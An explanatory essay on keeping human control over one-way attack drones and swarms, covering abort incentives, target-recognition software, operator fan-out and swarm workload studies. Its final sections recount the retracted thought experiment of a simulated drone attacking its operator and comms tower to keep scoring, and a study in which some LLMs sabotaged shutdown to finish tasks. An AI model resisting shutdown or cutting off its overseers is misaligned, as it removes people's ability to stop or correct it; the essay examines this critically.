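When an operator calls off a one-way drone's attack, the drone is still armed and in the air. A bomber crew can take unused bombs home, whereas the drone's operator can make another pass, look for a different target, crash the drone somewhere empty or let its battery run out. Farmland usually has somewhere the drone can come down harmlessly, but a city may not.

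Operators also have less reason to cancel an attack when the drone cannot return. Suppose an operator is unsure of a target and rates the attack's expected military value at 3 and its expected harm to civilians at 2, so that attacking is worth +1 before counting the drone. With a reusable drone worth 5 and a 30% chance of losing it, the attack is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the operator should bring the drone home. With a one-way drone, the army loses the machine whatever the operator does, so its value doesn't affect the choice and attacking is still worth +1. An operator whose one-way drone is running out of battery therefore has a reason to accept a target they would have passed up with a reusable one. Munitions that operators can land and reuse avoid some of this pressure, if someone can safely collect them with a live warhead.

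An abort function is also useless if the operator has no data link to the weapon. According to Bode and Watts, a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons, such as the Turkish Kargu-2, that were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The maker's chief executive replied that the company used its autonomous technology mostly for navigation. The panel gave the matter only one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, so the evidence is limited.

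Bode and Watts found that at least eight of the 24 munitions seemed to have software for recognising targets or objects. Most manufacturers still require a person to approve each attack, but Bode and Watts think many of the weapons could already attack without it. They argue that automation has reduced the quality of human control even where an operator remains. An operator who sees only what the software has marked as a tank may be able to abort the attack but have no good grounds for doing so.

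### How many machines one person can supervise

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, explains that US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. Drake, by contrast, wants one military operator to oversee several drones, setting their objectives and approving attacks while software does the routine flying. He says some older drones need 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance crews.

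Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage "fan-out". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as

(N + I)/I,

where I is the time the operator spends on a robot at each turn. N is the neglect time, meaning how long the robot can then go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum.

Accepting losses lets one operator keep more drones flying, but it doesn't help the operator judge targets any faster. Suppose each drone needs 10 seconds of attention and can then be left alone for 90 seconds before the risk of losing it becomes unacceptable. One person can manage ten of them. If the owner stops minding the losses, this neglect time might rise to 990 seconds and the number of drones to 100, although neither the drones nor the operator have improved. But if each drone comes across a possible target every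 five minutes, and the operator looks at each target for 10 seconds, the operator can manage only 30 drones. If judging a target properly takes 30 seconds, the number falls to ten.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that, in Olsen and Wood's early study of a simulated search, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person. Olsen and Wood thought the limit depended heavily on the task. Later field tests went far beyond eight. In November 2021 a DARPA programme had one person at a time direct a swarm of ground and air robots, some of them virtual, through a mock town at Fort Campbell in Kentucky. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander chose a "play", like a quarterback in American football. The vehicles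 then found their own way.

An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Only 377 of its 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%, indicated overload. The share was much higher in some busy periods, such as 16% during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

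The longest overload came later in the same shift and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. During it, the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemy had disabled, and how many needed new batteries. So even when losing a robot hardly matters, finding out which ones are left can take up attention the commander needs to supervise them.

These tests are good evidence that a trained person can direct about a hundred robots, but little evidence of how well that person can judge attacks. The only two commanders had both been on the project for four years. Enemies, civilians and bombs were represented by printed tags that the robots' cameras could easily read, and software looked up what each tag meant. Communications were also fragile. On one day, network failures disrupted the first hour and a half of a two-hour shift.

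Swarms of expendable drones shrink as they fight, which affects the people watching them. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy, but large increases reduced it. After a small decrease, viewers tended to report more mental effort than when the swarm had been the smaller size all along.

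If these results carry over to real operations, losing two drones would not immediately free an operator to watch the others more closely, and a large batch of replacements would temporarily make mistakes more likely. The effects were modest, and the participants were online volunteers doing a task that software could often do. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one maximum swarm size for every task.

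### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a drone that had attacked its own operator in a simulation. It had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. According to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, Hamilton said that training had reinforced destroying the missiles, so the drone attacked the operator when given a "no-go". He said that after further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

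No such test took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the correction that the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published on 2 June. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, adding, "We've never run that experiment." The War Zone, which had reported the story as a real test, added the correction to its article.

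The story therefore doesn't show how often software would attack its operator. As a thought experiment, it illustrates the earlier point that a program rewarded only for completed missions treats a recall order as an obstacle. It also assumes that the drone could attack without a signal from its operator, since otherwise destroying the tower wouldn't help. If the drone needed a coded approval for each attack, cutting off the operator would stop it from scoring again. But an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the link, which is one reason armies want weapons that need no approval.

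In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that some general-purpose AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to. This applies only partly to weapons, because many guidance programs, unlike those models, have no way to interfere with their own cut-off. The finding would matter more if an army put such a model in charge of a drone swarm and let it change the drones' settings.
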